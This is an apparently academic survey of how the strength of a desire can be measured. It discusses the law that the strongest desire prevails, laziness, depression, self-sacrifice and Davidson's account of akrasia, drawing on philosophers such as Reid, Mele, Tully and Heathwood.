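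Reid suggests two standards other than success for measuring a motive's strength. By what he calls the animal test, the stronger motive is the one that is easier to give in to or takes more effort to resist, which we judge by feeling. By the rational test, it is the one that it is more our duty, and more in our real interest, to follow. He thinks the law that the strongest motive prevails is true of animals by the animal test, but false of people by either test. Someone who wisely resists a temptation usually acts on the weaker motive by the animal test, and someone who foolishly gives in acts on the weaker motive by the rational test. So Reid thinks the law is trivial if we measure strength by success, and false of people if we use either of his tests.

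On Mele's causal account, a desire's strength is its power to produce an attempt, so it is not true by definition that the strongest desire prevails. Mele leaves open that some of the mechanisms connecting desires with attempts are biased for or against certain actions, in which case a weaker desire could prevail. A law stating that the strongest desire always prevails might therefore turn out to be false, so it would not be trivial.

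Reid had considered a similar reply. Someone might say that a motive's strength causes its tendency to prevail, and that we infer the cause from its effect, as we infer which of two weights is heavier from which side of the scale goes down. He objects that this assumes that motives are the only causes of what people do. In his view, motives are more like lawyers arguing a case. One side's winning doesn't show that it had the better lawyer, because the judge decided the case.

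That is a fair objection to the people Reid was arguing against, who used the law to show that nobody acts freely. *Motivational determinism* (Barnes 2023) defends a related view, that a person's prior motivation causally determines all her intentional actions. But a measure of desire requires only that desires make some causal difference to what people try to do, and that some make more difference than others. Reid would have rejected even that, because he thought motives influence us only as advice does. Most people who talk about strong desires do not share his view.

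We still need a way to find out how strong a desire is if we can observe only whether it prevails. The comparison with weights suggests one. Suppose a balance is our only way of weighing things. If one stone outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, we can predict that the first will outweigh the third, and the prediction could turn out false. Choices between gambles allow similar predictions. Suppose the woman choosing between jobs gives a fourth option, D, a score of 0.2. An even chance of A or D is then worth 0.6 to her, so she should prefer B for certain, which scores 0.7. If she regularly fails to choose as her scores predict, we should doubt that her desires have the strengths we assigned.

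Mele's reply therefore seems to defend the law successfully, but an explanation that appeals to a strongest desire can still be uninformative. If all we know about Martha is that she drove three hours to see Maia, we learn very little from the further claim that she most wanted to see Maia. We learn more from it if we also know what she has given up to see Maia on other occasions.

The law can also become trivial if "desire" is defined too broadly. Some philosophers hold that the belief that something is good or obligatory can move a person to act without any desire. If so, people sometimes act on no desire at all, let alone their strongest. A defender of the law could avoid this by calling any state that moves someone a desire, but then it would be true by definition that people act on desires. Sinhababu discusses this objection to Humean theories of motivation in general, and replies that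 desires have other effects by which we can recognise them. A person who wants something enjoys vividly imagining it, is pleased when it becomes more likely, and pays attention to whatever she associates with it. If people regularly acted without any of these signs, he would accept that his theory made false predictions.

Sinhababu's reply makes it a substantial claim that people act on their desires. It helps less in deciding which desire is strongest, because the signs of desire can conflict. He says that pleasure is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire, but the woman making breakfast takes more pleasure in the thought of bed than in the thought of getting things done. He can explain this, because he thinks that vivid images of something we want greatly increase our feelings about it and increase our motivation to get it by less. The warm bed she has just left is easier to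 picture than a productive day, so her feelings may exaggerate how much she wants to go back to bed.

### Two numbers instead of one

Everything so far assumes that one number can represent the force of a desire. Gert (2005), in *Breaking the law of desire*, argues that this may be wrong for many desires. He suggests that we may need two values to describe a desire's capacity to motivate, neither of which is its strength. If he is right, it may often be a mistake to insist that two conflicting desires must either differ in strength or be equally strong. He does not attribute this to vagueness or to the difficulty of finding out how strong desires are.

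A simple model shows how this could happen. Let one number stand for a desire's power to override other desires, and let another stand for how much power it takes to override it. A person can act on one desire instead of another if the power of the first is at least as great as the power needed to override the second. Suppose that someone has these three desires:

| Desire | Power to override others | Power needed to override it |
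|---|---|---|
| To go out for coffee | 3 | 3 |
| To go on holiday | 7 | 7 |
| To give to charity | 8 | 2 |

She will always choose the holiday over coffee, since 7 is more than 3. But her desire to give to charity can make her give up the holiday, because 8 is more than 7, and she can still keep the money for coffee, because 3 is more than 2. There is nothing odd about this, since many people would make a large sacrifice for a good cause and also walk past a collecting tin just because they fancied a coffee.

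Her desire to give seems neither stronger nor weaker than her desire for coffee, since she may act on either. But if that makes the two equally strong, her desires to give and to take the holiday must also be equally strong, since she may act on either of those too. It would follow that she wants coffee as much as the holiday, and she doesn't. Neither column gives the strength of her desire to give, since one would place it above her desire for the holiday and the other below her desire for coffee.

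If every desire has a single strength, her desire to give might still vary, from very strong when she has just read about a famine to weak when she is in a hurry. This would produce the same pattern of choices. It is hard to rule out by watching her, because she makes only one choice on any one occasion, and we never see what else she could have done in exactly the same state. If her choices still went both ways when we kept her mood and circumstances as constant as we could, that would be some evidence for two values.

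### Desires that no action can serve

Some desires do not seem to move anyone to do anything. A mathematician may want a conjecture to be true. Humberstone noticed that we also want to keep things we already have, and such a desire may call for no action. People still want some of these things more than others. A woman in a hospital waiting room wants her brother's operation to succeed much more than she wants her team to win that night, though she can't do anything about either.

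Pineda-Oliva has a natural answer to cases like this, which is that someone who wants the temperature to drop would try to make it drop if she came to believe she could. Likewise, if the woman in the waiting room thought she could help either her brother or her team, she would help her brother. This answer fails for Strawson's weather watchers, who have no dispositions to behave, whatever they believe. It also works badly for some human desires mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person might want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. If she lobbied the committee and won as a result, she would not have got quite what she wanted. Someone else might want pi to be a rational number, and it is hard to say what he would do if he believed he could make it one.

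A supporter of the motivational account could insist that even a desire for something impossible involves some disposition to act, though reasonable people are unlikely to act on it. They could also say that these are wishes, not desires. But calling them wishes doesn't help much to explain their strength. Someone can wish more strongly never to have been born than for pi to be rational, and we would still need to explain what makes one wish stronger.

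Mele suggests restricting the account to what he calls action-desires, which are essentially motivation to do something. Burdman thinks this makes the account more credible but less general. How much the lost generality matters depends on what the measure is for. To explain why someone acted, we need only the desires that could move her, so we lose very little. The restriction is a bigger problem for a desire theory of well-being, because much of what people want for themselves and others is outside their control.

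### Force that varies

The force of a desire can also change while the person seems to want the thing as much as ever. The encyclopedia's example is a desire for the welfare of a child, Cecilia. Someone who loves her may be more disposed to help her when he is cheerful than when he is low, and when he is wide awake than when sleepy. He may also do more for a benefit she will get today than for one she will get next month. It would be strange to say that his desire for her welfare weakens whenever he is tired.

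How someone describes a thing to himself can have a similar effect. Sinhababu retells a story Hume used about Themistocles, who had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greeks' ships, which were gathered in a nearby port. He told the Athenians only that his plan would benefit them greatly, and they sent Aristides to hear it. Aristides reported that the plan was very advantageous but very unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. Hume thought the Athenians could reject the plan without an intense desire for justice, because they had only a general idea of its advantage, and such an idea is hard to picture. Sinhababu adds that they might well have voted the other way if they had been able to imagine the burning ships and the raids to come. The advertisement in Baker's record shop may work on customers in the same way.

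Some of this variation is less troubling than it looks. A sleepy man may fail to get up and help Cecilia because his desire to sleep has become stronger, while his desire to help her is as forceful as before. And if a low mood halves the force of all his desires, their order stays the same. The scores we would get from gambles also stay the same, since they depend only on the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes. But moods do not usually affect all desires equally. Someone in a low mood may lose interest in helping other people but still be willing to watch television, and the order of his desires then changes.

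We could measure force only under standard conditions, such as when someone is rested, calm and well informed. But then we would have to explain why those conditions are the right ones. We can't use whatever conditions are usual for the person, because the parent of a newborn may be exhausted for most of a year. If we say that a rested parent's choices are a better guide to what she really wants, we assume that we already have some idea of how much she wants things, apart from the force of her desires.

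Mele's remark about biased mechanisms suggests another answer. Perhaps the desire to help Cecilia stays as strong as before, as it seems to, and tiredness only makes it harder for the desire to produce an attempt. But then a stronger desire could lose to a weaker one just because the person was tired, so the law of desire would need an exception. We would also need evidence about whether tiredness weakens the desire or interferes between the desire and the attempt. We can't get this from the person's choices alone, because he would stay in bed either way.

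## Laziness, depression and self-sacrifice

Some people go for months or years doing much less about what they want than their feelings would suggest, and some give up what they seem to want badly for something they seem to want less. We may be wrong about how strong their desires are, or perhaps desires can motivate people out of proportion to their strength. Mariqueo-Russell uses "proportionalism" for the view that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength, which rules out the second possibility. If a desire's strength just is its motivational force, proportionalism is true by definition, so a convincing exception to it would be a reason to measure strength in some other way.

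### Laziness

Following Humberstone's *Wanting, getting, having*, Baker describes one form of laziness in which a person's desires move her much less than their felt intensity would suggest. For example, she would be delighted to speak Italian and is sorry that she can't, but she never opens the textbook.

This account describes a mismatch between feeling and motivation, but it leaves open which of them is the strength of her desire. If strength is felt intensity, she strongly wants to speak Italian, but the desire fails to move her. If strength is motivational force, she only weakly wants to, however delighted she would be to speak it.

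Baker's two office workers differ in just this way, since a clean office would please them equally but only one will clean. Baker adds that the lazy one will go out in the rain for a coffee she will barely enjoy. He also describes the reverse of laziness, in someone who compulsively checks her email although she gets very little out of it. If we measure felt intensity by pleasure at the outcome, and for now judge force simply by what each person does, we get these results:

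| Desires | By pleasure at the outcome | By what the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The two workers' desires for a clean office | Equally strong | The willing worker's is stronger |
| The lazy worker's desires for a clean office and for coffee | Clean office is stronger | Coffee is stronger |
| The compulsive checker's desire to look at her email | Weak | Strong |

Neither column is right every time. Baker judges that the willing worker wants a clean office more, which favours the right-hand column. But it would be odd to say that the email checker badly wants to see her messages, and this favours the left-hand column. The craving version of felt intensity gives a different answer about her, because she may feel a nagging urge to look even though looking gives her no pleasure.

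### A weak desire or a dislike of effort?

Actions are only rough evidence of a desire's force, because some take more effort than others. Perhaps the lazy worker's desire for a clean office is as forceful as anyone's, and she just hates cleaning. Suppose her desire for a clean office has a strength of 6 and her aversion to cleaning a strength of 8, while her desire for coffee has a strength of 2 and her aversion to a short walk in the rain a strength of 1. She leaves the office dirty but goes for the coffee, because only her desire for coffee is stronger than the aversion opposing it. Yet she wants a clean office three times as much as she wants coffee. The willing worker may want a clean office just as much as she does, but have an aversion to cleaning of only 3.

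If this is right, the lazy worker is no exception to proportionalism. Her strongest desire is to avoid cleaning, and she acts on it.

A variation that is not Baker's can help test this description. Suppose the lazy worker has a button on her desk that will clean her office instantly. She knows it works, and pressing it takes no effort and has no downside for anyone. If she presses it, her desire passes the "all else equal" test for motivational force, and only the effort of cleaning kept her from acting on it before. If she enjoys the thought of a clean office but doesn't press the button, effort was not the obstacle, and her desire lacks motivational force.

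Pressing the button shows only that her desire has some force, since even a very weak desire is enough to make someone press a button when nothing opposes it. To rank her desires, we need a second button that produces a coffee and a rule that she may press only one. If she chooses the clean office, that desire has more force, so the two measures agree and the middle row of the table was misleading. If she chooses the coffee, the measures do conflict.

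Most people we call lazy would surely press the first button. Much ordinary laziness is therefore a gap between what people feel and what they do, rather than between what they feel and the motivational force of their desires. But the buttons don't settle Baker's comparison between the two workers, because both would press even if one wanted a clean office much more than the other. We could ask how long each would spend on some other chore to get a clean office, but we would need to know that they dislike that chore equally.

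Explaining laziness by aversion is also too easy if the only evidence of the aversion is that the person does nothing, because any inactivity would then show a strong aversion to effort. An aversion should have other signs, such as dread of the task beforehand and relief when someone cancels it. The lazy worker's trip for coffee suggests that she doesn't mind effort in general, so she would have to dislike cleaning in particular. We could check this by seeing how she reacts to other kinds of work.

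We can test the email case by making it harder to check. Looking at a phone takes almost no effort, so someone who does it fifty times a day may have only a weak desire that nothing opposes. Suppose she leaves the phone upstairs. If she stops checking, her desire never had much force. If she climbs the stairs every ten minutes while trying to work, her desire has a good deal of force, but we still have to decide whether she wants to read her email as much as her behavior suggests.

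### What depression takes away

Some severely depressed people might not press the button. Andrew Solomon had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel, but when his first came out to good reviews, he was depressed and felt nothing. Later, even having lunch seemed an overwhelming effort, because he would have to get the food out, put it on a plate, cut it up, chew it and swallow it. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, uses Solomon's description to introduce a problem for desire theories of well-being. Solomon's state is also a problem for the button test, since even pressing a button may seem like a lot of work to someone so depressed.

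Tully focuses on anhedonia, which takes two forms. In motivational anhedonia, a person has little or no motivation to do things she used to enjoy. In consummatory anhedonia, she gets little or no pleasure from doing them. Some depressed people have only the motivational form. They expect to enjoy very little but still enjoy things when they get them.

Suppose a depressed woman no longer rings her friends and doesn't look forward to seeing them, but is happy when they turn up. Her desire for their company is weak if we measure it by what she does or by how pleasant she finds the thought of seeing them, but strong if we measure it by her pleasure when they arrive. Tully says it is somewhat unclear whether people like her have lost their desires. That seems fair, and we should expect it if the usual signs of desire have stopped occurring together.

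When someone has both forms of anhedonia, Tully thinks it much clearer that the desire itself has gone. He describes how this can happen gradually. A person gets less pleasure from something, so she expects less from it next time and is less motivated to pursue it, until the goal seems pointless to her. Since she neither pursues it nor enjoys getting it, philosophers who connect desire with motivation and those who connect it with pleasure can agree that she no longer wants it.

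In the worst cases this might happen to all of a person's desires, which Tully calls "complete conative collapse". He takes his example from Viktor Frankl, who described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks, ignored roll call and meals, and responded to neither threats nor punishments. If these prisoners wanted nothing, none of their desires was frustrated. A desire theory therefore seems to imply that they were not badly off, that a beating would not harm them, and that freedom would not benefit them. Tully finds these conclusions absurd, so he rejects desire theories.

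One might object that depression masks desires without removing them. When people recover, most of their old desires seem to come back, and it is very unlikely that they rebuilt them all from nothing. Tully replies that many desires do not come back, and that recovery is slow enough for people to rebuild a good many. He also suggests a way to tell, in principle, whether a desire is masked or gone. If a vase stops being fragile because its microscopic structure has changed, it has lost its disposition to break. Likewise, if neurological damage has destroyed whatever in the brain underlies a desire, the desire is gone. This test is sensible, but we can't carry it out by talking to someone or watching her.

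Tully adds that satisfying a masked desire does not seem to benefit anyone. He imagines that mild depression has masked his desire for lasagna, his favourite food, and that a friend makes him some. He tastes the cheese and tomato but gets no pleasure from them, and he doubts that the meal is any better for him than another equally nutritious one. Mariqueo-Russell replies that Tully may want to enjoy lasagna, not just eat it, in which case his desire is still unsatisfied. This is plausible for food, but less so for a desire such as Solomon's to publish a novel, which he satisfied whether or not he enjoyed it.

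### The father who missed the wedding

Other depressed people insist that they still want things. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, discusses Russell Goddard, whose story comes from a book by Solomon. Goddard knew that his son's wedding would be emotional, and that anything emotional, good or bad, set him off. He had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it anyway to be ready for the wedding. It didn't work, and on the day he couldn't get out of bed. He said that missing the wedding broke his heart.

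Swartzer also quotes Caitlin Davies, who described her depression in a television series. She wanted to go outside and be with her friends, and she said twice that it made no difference how much she wanted to. Swartzer concludes that depression sometimes stops a person's desires from motivating her without weakening them. If so, the strength of a desire differs from the strength of a person's motivation.

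Goddard felt a very intense desire to be at the wedding. His behavior that day suggests that this desire had no motivational force, but he had earlier undergone a treatment he hated in order to go, which suggests that it had a great deal. It is hard to believe that he stopped wanting to go just before the wedding and was heartbroken anyway.

Goddard had no motivation to attend his son's wedding. Swartzer points out that a philosopher who insists that desires must motivate would have to deny much more than that Goddard wanted to attend. We normally explain why a father goes to his son's wedding by saying that he cares about his son's happiness and wants to support him. If any such attitude would have motivated Goddard, then he had none of them, and perhaps he didn't even love his son.

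A more promising reply is that Goddard was only slightly motivated and mistook this for having no motivation. Swartzer accepts that this possibility keeps his examples from being decisive. But the reply supports only the claim that desires always motivate at least a little, not proportionalism, because a slight motivation is far too small for a desire whose frustration broke his heart.

A better way to defend it is to appeal to Goddard's beliefs. Mele, replying to a similar objection about a jogger who is too tired to try another lap, says that nobody can desire to do something she is convinced she would fail to do. She can only wish that she could. Swartzer considers extending this to depression. Dogs that have learned they cannot escape an electric shock may stop trying, even when escape later becomes possible. Some psychologists think depressed people are similar, because they tend to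 blame bad events on their own lasting faults and so expect to fail.

This explanation fits the simple model in which motivation is the strength of a desire multiplied by the chance of satisfying it. If Goddard's desire had a strength of 10 but he thought he had no chance of getting to the wedding, his motivation to set off was 10 × 0 = 0. His desire could still have had its full strength in the dispositional sense, because he might have gone at once if he had believed he could get there.

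Even if his attitude was a wish, it may also have been a desire. Swartzer illustrates this with Marty and Doc Brown from the film *Back to the Future*. Marty thinks time travel is impossible and merely wishes he could do it. Then he learns that Doc Brown believes he has built a working time machine, and he begins to think there is a small chance that time travel is possible. It would be strange if this slight change in his beliefs gave him a new desire, so he probably wanted to travel in time all along.

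Aversion is another possible explanation, as it was for laziness. Goddard said that emotional events set him off, so he may have dreaded the wedding even more than he wanted to be there. Mariqueo-Russell allows that aversions might explain the turmoil in a case like this. But he thinks they are less convincing when a depressed person lies in bed without turmoil, since people in that state usually report a lack of motivation and not an aversion to getting up. We would have to suppose that they have powerful aversions they never mention. This objection is good in general, but it doesn't apply to Solomon's lunch, because he did report that eating had come to seem terribly hard.

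The wedding case therefore makes it very likely that Goddard's desire survived. It is much less clear that it lost its force, because he may have thought he couldn't go or been too afraid to. We would know more if his family had offered to carry him there and he had believed he could bear it.

### The patient who refuses treatment

Spaid (2020) argues in his doctoral dissertation that depressed people desire almost nothing and satisfy nearly all of the few desires they have. A desire theory of well-being would then seem to imply that they are relatively well off. Mariqueo-Russell quotes one of Spaid's fictional examples, Jane, a woman who knows she has clinical depression. She understands that treatment would give her back the desires and joys that most people have, but she refuses it because she doesn't care about the outcome and thinks that nothing is worth doing.

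Goddard accepted a treatment he hated because he still wanted something. Jane turns down a treatment she knows is effective, and nothing in the example suggests that missing out on a normal life upsets her. Her desire for a normal life therefore seems to have gone, whether we measure it by felt intensity or by motivational force. Spaid supports the example with testimony from people who have had depression, so we can't easily dismiss it as unrealistic.

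Mariqueo-Russell suggests instead that Jane has a desire to be badly off, perhaps because she thinks she is worthless, and that it motivates her out of proportion to its strength. He points out that she refuses treatment when she could just be indifferent to it. But a person who sees no point in getting better has no reason to put up with even the minor trouble of treatment, so we can explain her refusal without any desire to be badly off. Mariqueo-Russell admits that a general desire of this kind is somewhat contrived, and says that depression more often encourages particular self-destructive desires. Such desires may well exist, but Spaid describes nothing in Jane that suggests she has one.

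Depression seems to remove a desire in some people, as it apparently did with Jane, and to leave it in place but stop the person from acting on it in others, as with Goddard. This allows a partial defence of desire theories, since Mariqueo-Russell can say that severe depression harms people like Goddard by frustrating desires they still have. He says that depression deprives people with no desires at all of future goods, which makes them worse off than they might have been but does not put them in a bad state now. He accepts this result because he thinks such cases are rare. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only for depressed people who have neither desires nor feelings, and that this weakens the objection.

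### Self-sacrifice

A lazy or depressed person does too little to get what she seems to want. Someone who sacrifices herself does a great deal for others, apparently at the expense of what she wants for herself. In 1980 Mark Overvold argued that desire theories of well-being make self-sacrifice impossible. *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy* (1991) calls his objection devastating.

Overvold imagined a man who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive college. He has no money, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go to college and have happy lives. Obviously he sacrificed himself. But he did it voluntarily, knowing what would happen, so it was apparently what he most wanted. If what is best for a person is whatever he most wants when he knows the facts, then his death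 was best for him and he sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to anyone who acts voluntarily and knows the consequences.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, answers that this argument works only against desire theories that say the best life for a person is whichever of his possible lives he now prefers. Heathwood instead judges each life by how well it would satisfy the desires the person would have during it. If the father had lived, he would sometimes have felt guilty about his sons, but he would have got over it and had many years in which he mostly got what he wanted. By this standard, that life would have been much better for him than the one he chose.

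Heathwood argues that a man who vividly understood all this might still not have chosen to live, because people can know what they will want later without being moved by it now, as when they put off going to the dentist. People can also choose against their future desires without being weak-willed. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two possible lives. In one, she will enjoy every luxury, and want to, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she will toil unwillingly while everyone else flourishes, and she will no longer want them to. She chooses the second life, knowing that the first would satisfy her desires far better.

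Heathwood's answer lets him keep the assumption that people do what they most want at the time. This assumption is more of a problem when the sacrifice lasts only an evening. In one of his examples, Alice badly wants to go dancing, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it would be right. If she stays all evening because she wants to be there more than at the disco, she seems to be getting what she most wants the whole time.

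Heathwood replies that we also have to consider what Alice would have wanted at the disco, such as to dance with her partner and hear the song that was playing. Her desire to be at the soup kitchen would probably have faded. So the disco might have satisfied her desires better, even though she never wanted to be there as much as she wanted to stay at the soup kitchen. If we stipulate that her desires would not have changed like this, Heathwood thinks it is less intuitive that she made a sacrifice.

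Mariqueo-Russell thinks this leaves out what some sacrifices are like for the person making them. Suppose you spend a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when you could have been in the park. The work is important but dull, and it feels as if you are frustrating stronger desires than you are satisfying. On his view, that feeling is accurate. You want to be in the park more than you want to hand out leaflets, but you act on the weaker desire because it motivates you out of proportion to its strength. This makes you worse off straight away, so we can explain the sacrifice without mentioning desires you will have later or would have had in the park.

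This is an attractive explanation, but it relies on the feeling to show which desire is stronger. Someone who measures strength by motivational force can reply that the park is close by and easy to picture, while cleaner air is remote. Hume would have expected the desire for the park to be more violent, but would not have concluded that it was stronger. Mariqueo-Russell needs a measure of strength that does not depend on motivation, but does not defend one in detail.

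Mariqueo-Russell discusses another explanation, from Sinhababu. Aversions can motivate people too, but they feel different from desires. Perhaps you hand out the leaflets because you are averse to falling short morally. Avoiding something bad may not bring the satisfaction that fulfilling a desire usually does, which would explain why the day feels like a sacrifice. Mariqueo-Russell objects that if aversion were the only motive, we would expect people to feel relieved when they sacrifice themselves, and they seldom do. He gives no evidence about how often they do, and someone who has just kept a burdensome promise may well feel relieved. Still, aversion seems unlikely to explain every sacrifice, especially those that people make eagerly for someone they love.

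If your aversion to falling short is strong enough, you are not acting on a weaker desire when you go leafleting. You would have felt terrible in the park about not going, and that distress counts towards felt intensity just as much as your pleasure in the sunshine does. But then it is doubtful whether you sacrificed anything. Heathwood says the same about a man who gives to charity and would have felt so guilty otherwise that he would have been worse off. We can praise his generosity, but he is no worse off for giving.

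### Other reasons to reject proportionalism

Mariqueo-Russell doesn't want his case to rest only on problems about well-being, so he gives independent reasons for thinking that a desire's motivational force can differ from its strength. Someone who wants to pay off her credit card before she incurs a fine may forget about it, and the desire then doesn't motivate her. Anger has the opposite effect, and he thinks the desire that comes with road rage is fairly minor but disproportionately motivating. He accepts that no single example is decisive, but thinks that together they make proportionalism unattractive.

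He also argues that most theories of desire don't need proportionalism, including those that explain desire by pleasure, by learning from rewards, or by beliefs about what is good. Giving it up conflicts only with some motivational theories, chiefly those on which a desire simply is a state of being motivated. Mariqueo-Russell thinks such theories are plainly wrong, because we often want something but have no idea how to get it, or think we have little chance, and our motivation drops while the desire stays the same.

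These examples refute the view that a desire is exactly as strong as the motivation it is producing now. They are less of a problem for the dispositional measure, because the test for motivational force already controls for differences in what people remember and how likely they think they are to succeed. The woman who forgot her credit card bill would pay it if someone reminded her, and the person who thinks she has no chance would try if she thought she had a good one. The angry driver's desire can be brief and still be very strong while it lasts.

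To refute the dispositional measure as well, we would need someone who has both desires in mind, thinks she can satisfy either, finds neither much harder to satisfy than the other, and still acts on the one she wants less. A depressed person who has no aversion to getting up and no doubt that she could might be an example, if such people exist. Mariqueo-Russell's other candidate is weakness of will, particularly the clear-eyed kind, in which a person may feel that she is undermining her own stronger desires as she acts.

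## Akrasia: acting against one's judgement of what is best

Someone who acts akratically acts freely and intentionally while thinking that something else would be better. We can rank her desires by how intensely she feels them, by how strongly they move her, and by which option she judges to be better, and these three rankings need not agree. So she need not be acting on a desire that is weaker by every measure, though she may seem to be, since she often has both options in mind and could easily take either.

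Davidson (1970), in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, describes a case of akrasia in which he gives in to a sense of duty rather than, as people usually imagine, to pleasure. He has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up would spoil his calm and might cost him some sleep, so he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush is too strong for him, and he wearily gets up.

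### Davidson's three principles

Davidson's puzzle comes from three principles, each of which seems self-evident to him:

1. If a person wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *x* if she intentionally does either.
2. If a person judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then she wants to do *x* more than *y*.
3. People sometimes act akratically.

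Principle 1 is a version of the law of desire for a choice between two actions. Suppose a smoker judges that it would be better to leave a cigarette in the packet than to smoke it, and thinks she is free to do either. Principle 2 implies that she wants to leave it there more than she wants to smoke it. Principle 1 then implies that she will leave it there if she intentionally does either. So if both principles are true, it seems that nobody who thinks she is free to refrain ever smokes against her better judgement.

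Davidson keeps all three principles by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. He compares practical reasoning with weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. A forecaster who sees both would contradict herself if she concluded outright that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. She should judge only how likely rain is given each sign. She can then judge how likely it is given all her evidence, but that judgement is still relative to the evidence.

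Reasons for action work in the same way. Given the harm to her lungs, it would be better for the smoker not to smoke, and given the pleasure, it would be better to smoke. She may also judge that not smoking is better given everything she thinks relevant. Davidson calls this a judgement "all things considered", and it is still relative to her reasons. Principle 2 is about outright judgements, which are not relative to reasons. The akratic smoker thinks that her reasons as a whole favour not smoking, but she judges outright that smoking is better, wants to smoke more than she wants not to, and smokes. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

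The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* compares Davidson's akratic person to Hercule Poirot at the stage when he sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it. But many akratic people seem to have reached a conclusion. In Michael Bratman's example, Sam is depressed and has drunk most of a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam judges outright that drinking is better, and nothing in the story suggests that he does.

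Rejecting principle 2 is more common. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) does so, and argues that Davidson's solution merely rephrases the problem. Mele also thinks that the force of a person's desire may not match her evaluation of its object. For example, a reward close at hand can move her much more than she thinks it is worth.

Davidson was reluctant to give up principle 2 because he was drawn to the idea that a sincere belief about what one ought to do must show in one's inclinations. But that idea supports only the claim that Sam has some desire to abstain, not that he wants to abstain more than he wants to drink. Davidson also warned that the problem will return as long as some word can convincingly replace "wants" in both principles.

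None of the three rankings seems to give "wants more" a single meaning that supports both principles. If wanting something more means being more strongly motivated to do it, principle 1 is plausible but principle 2 is false of Sam. If it means feeling a more intense desire, principle 1 is false of the woman who longs for her bed while making breakfast, and principle 2 is false of almost anyone who thinks she should go to the dentist. If it means judging something better, principle 2 is trivial, but principle 1 then means that people always do what they judge better, which is what we were trying to find out. So we can reject principle 2 as a claim about motivational force and still explain why it sounded right. We were probably using "wants" in different senses when we accepted the two principles.

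If the force of a desire can differ greatly from the person's judgement, akrasia may look like compulsion. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether someone acts freely when she is horrified by the idea of doing something but finds herself doing it anyway. Perhaps she doesn't. But J. L. Austin, whom Davidson quotes, pointed out that people often give in to temptation calmly. At a college dinner with one portion of ice cream for each person, Austin helps himself to two. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down, and he could easily have taken only one.

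### An intense craving and an idle habit

Suppose a smoker has an intense craving, thinks it would be better not to smoke, and smokes. Her desire to smoke is both the one she feels more intensely and the one that moves her more. She most wants to smoke by either measure, so her case gives us no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

Suppose a woman is lying in bed at one in the morning, scrolling through her phone. She is exhausted, longs to be asleep, and thinks sleeping would be much better. Nothing on the phone interests her much and she has no craving to go on, but she scrolls for another hour. In *Value-deflationist self-control*, Koi (2026) describes a similar experience of picking up a phone to text a parent and reading a university administrator's newsletter instead. Koi didn't think the newsletter was worth more than the text, but read it just because it caught Koi's attention.

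The rankings in these cases come out as follows, if we judge force by what the person does and assume that the woman at breakfast thinks it best to get on with her day:

| Person | Judges better | Feels more intensely | Is more moved to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Not smoking | Smoking | Smoking |
| Woman with her phone | Sleeping | Sleeping | Scrolling |
| Davidson in bed | Staying in bed | Hard to say | Brushing his teeth |
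| Woman making breakfast (not akratic) | Getting on with the day | Going back to bed | Getting on with the day |

The woman with her phone comes close to being a counterexample to measuring a desire's strength by its motivational force. She longs for sleep and thinks it better, but she scrolls, even though she is thinking about both options, believes she could take either, and would need hardly any effort to put the phone down. Someone who measures strength by force can reply that neither her longing nor her judgement is the measure, and that she wants to scroll more. The case doesn't refute this reply, but anyone who gives it must accept that what a person most wants may be something she doesn't crave, hardly enjoys, and thinks a waste of time.

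He could avoid this by saying that she scrolls out of habit and that desire has little to do with it. That may well be true of a lot of scrolling. But then she may not be scrolling intentionally, in which case she isn't akratic. As with the woman who compulsively checks her email, we could find out how much force her desire has by making the phone harder to use.

Judgement doesn't reliably decide between force and feeling. It agrees with feeling in her case and with force in the case of the woman at breakfast, and it can also disagree with both. The encyclopedia describes Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought it best to do a PhD in chemistry. She becomes more and more restless, sad and unmotivated, but she discounts these feelings whenever she reconsiders. Then she quits on impulse, still thinking she ought to stay. It would be odd to insist that she most wanted to stay,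 when only her judgement suggests it.

Akrasia therefore counts against the idea that people want things in proportion to how good they judge them to be, but it doesn't show whether motivational force or felt intensity is the better measure of desire. The smoker's case doesn't favour either measure, and the case of the woman with her phone shows only that we have to choose between them.

### How can anyone resist what she most wants?

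People often resist temptation, and this is puzzling too if they always do what they most want. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith take the puzzle from a children's story in which Frog tells Toad that willpower means trying not to do something you really want to do. Suppose Toad wants to eat another biscuit now more than he wants to do anything else. If he tries not to eat it, he is trying intentionally, so by the law of desire, trying not to eat it must be what he most wants to do. His desire to resist would then have to be both stronger and weaker than his desire for the biscuit.

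The puzzle is about resisting a temptation when it is strongest, and it doesn't arise for planning ahead. A woman who needs to work late on Friday can email her friends on Wednesday that she won't be at the pub, knowing they will tease her if she turns up. On Wednesday she most wants to make sure she works on Friday, and she acts on that desire.

Kennett and Smith answer that self-control at that moment is not an action. A picture of biscuits as lumps of fat may just come into Toad's mind and weaken his desire for them before he acts on it. They don't think he could call up the picture on purpose, because his strongest desire wouldn't lead him to do so.

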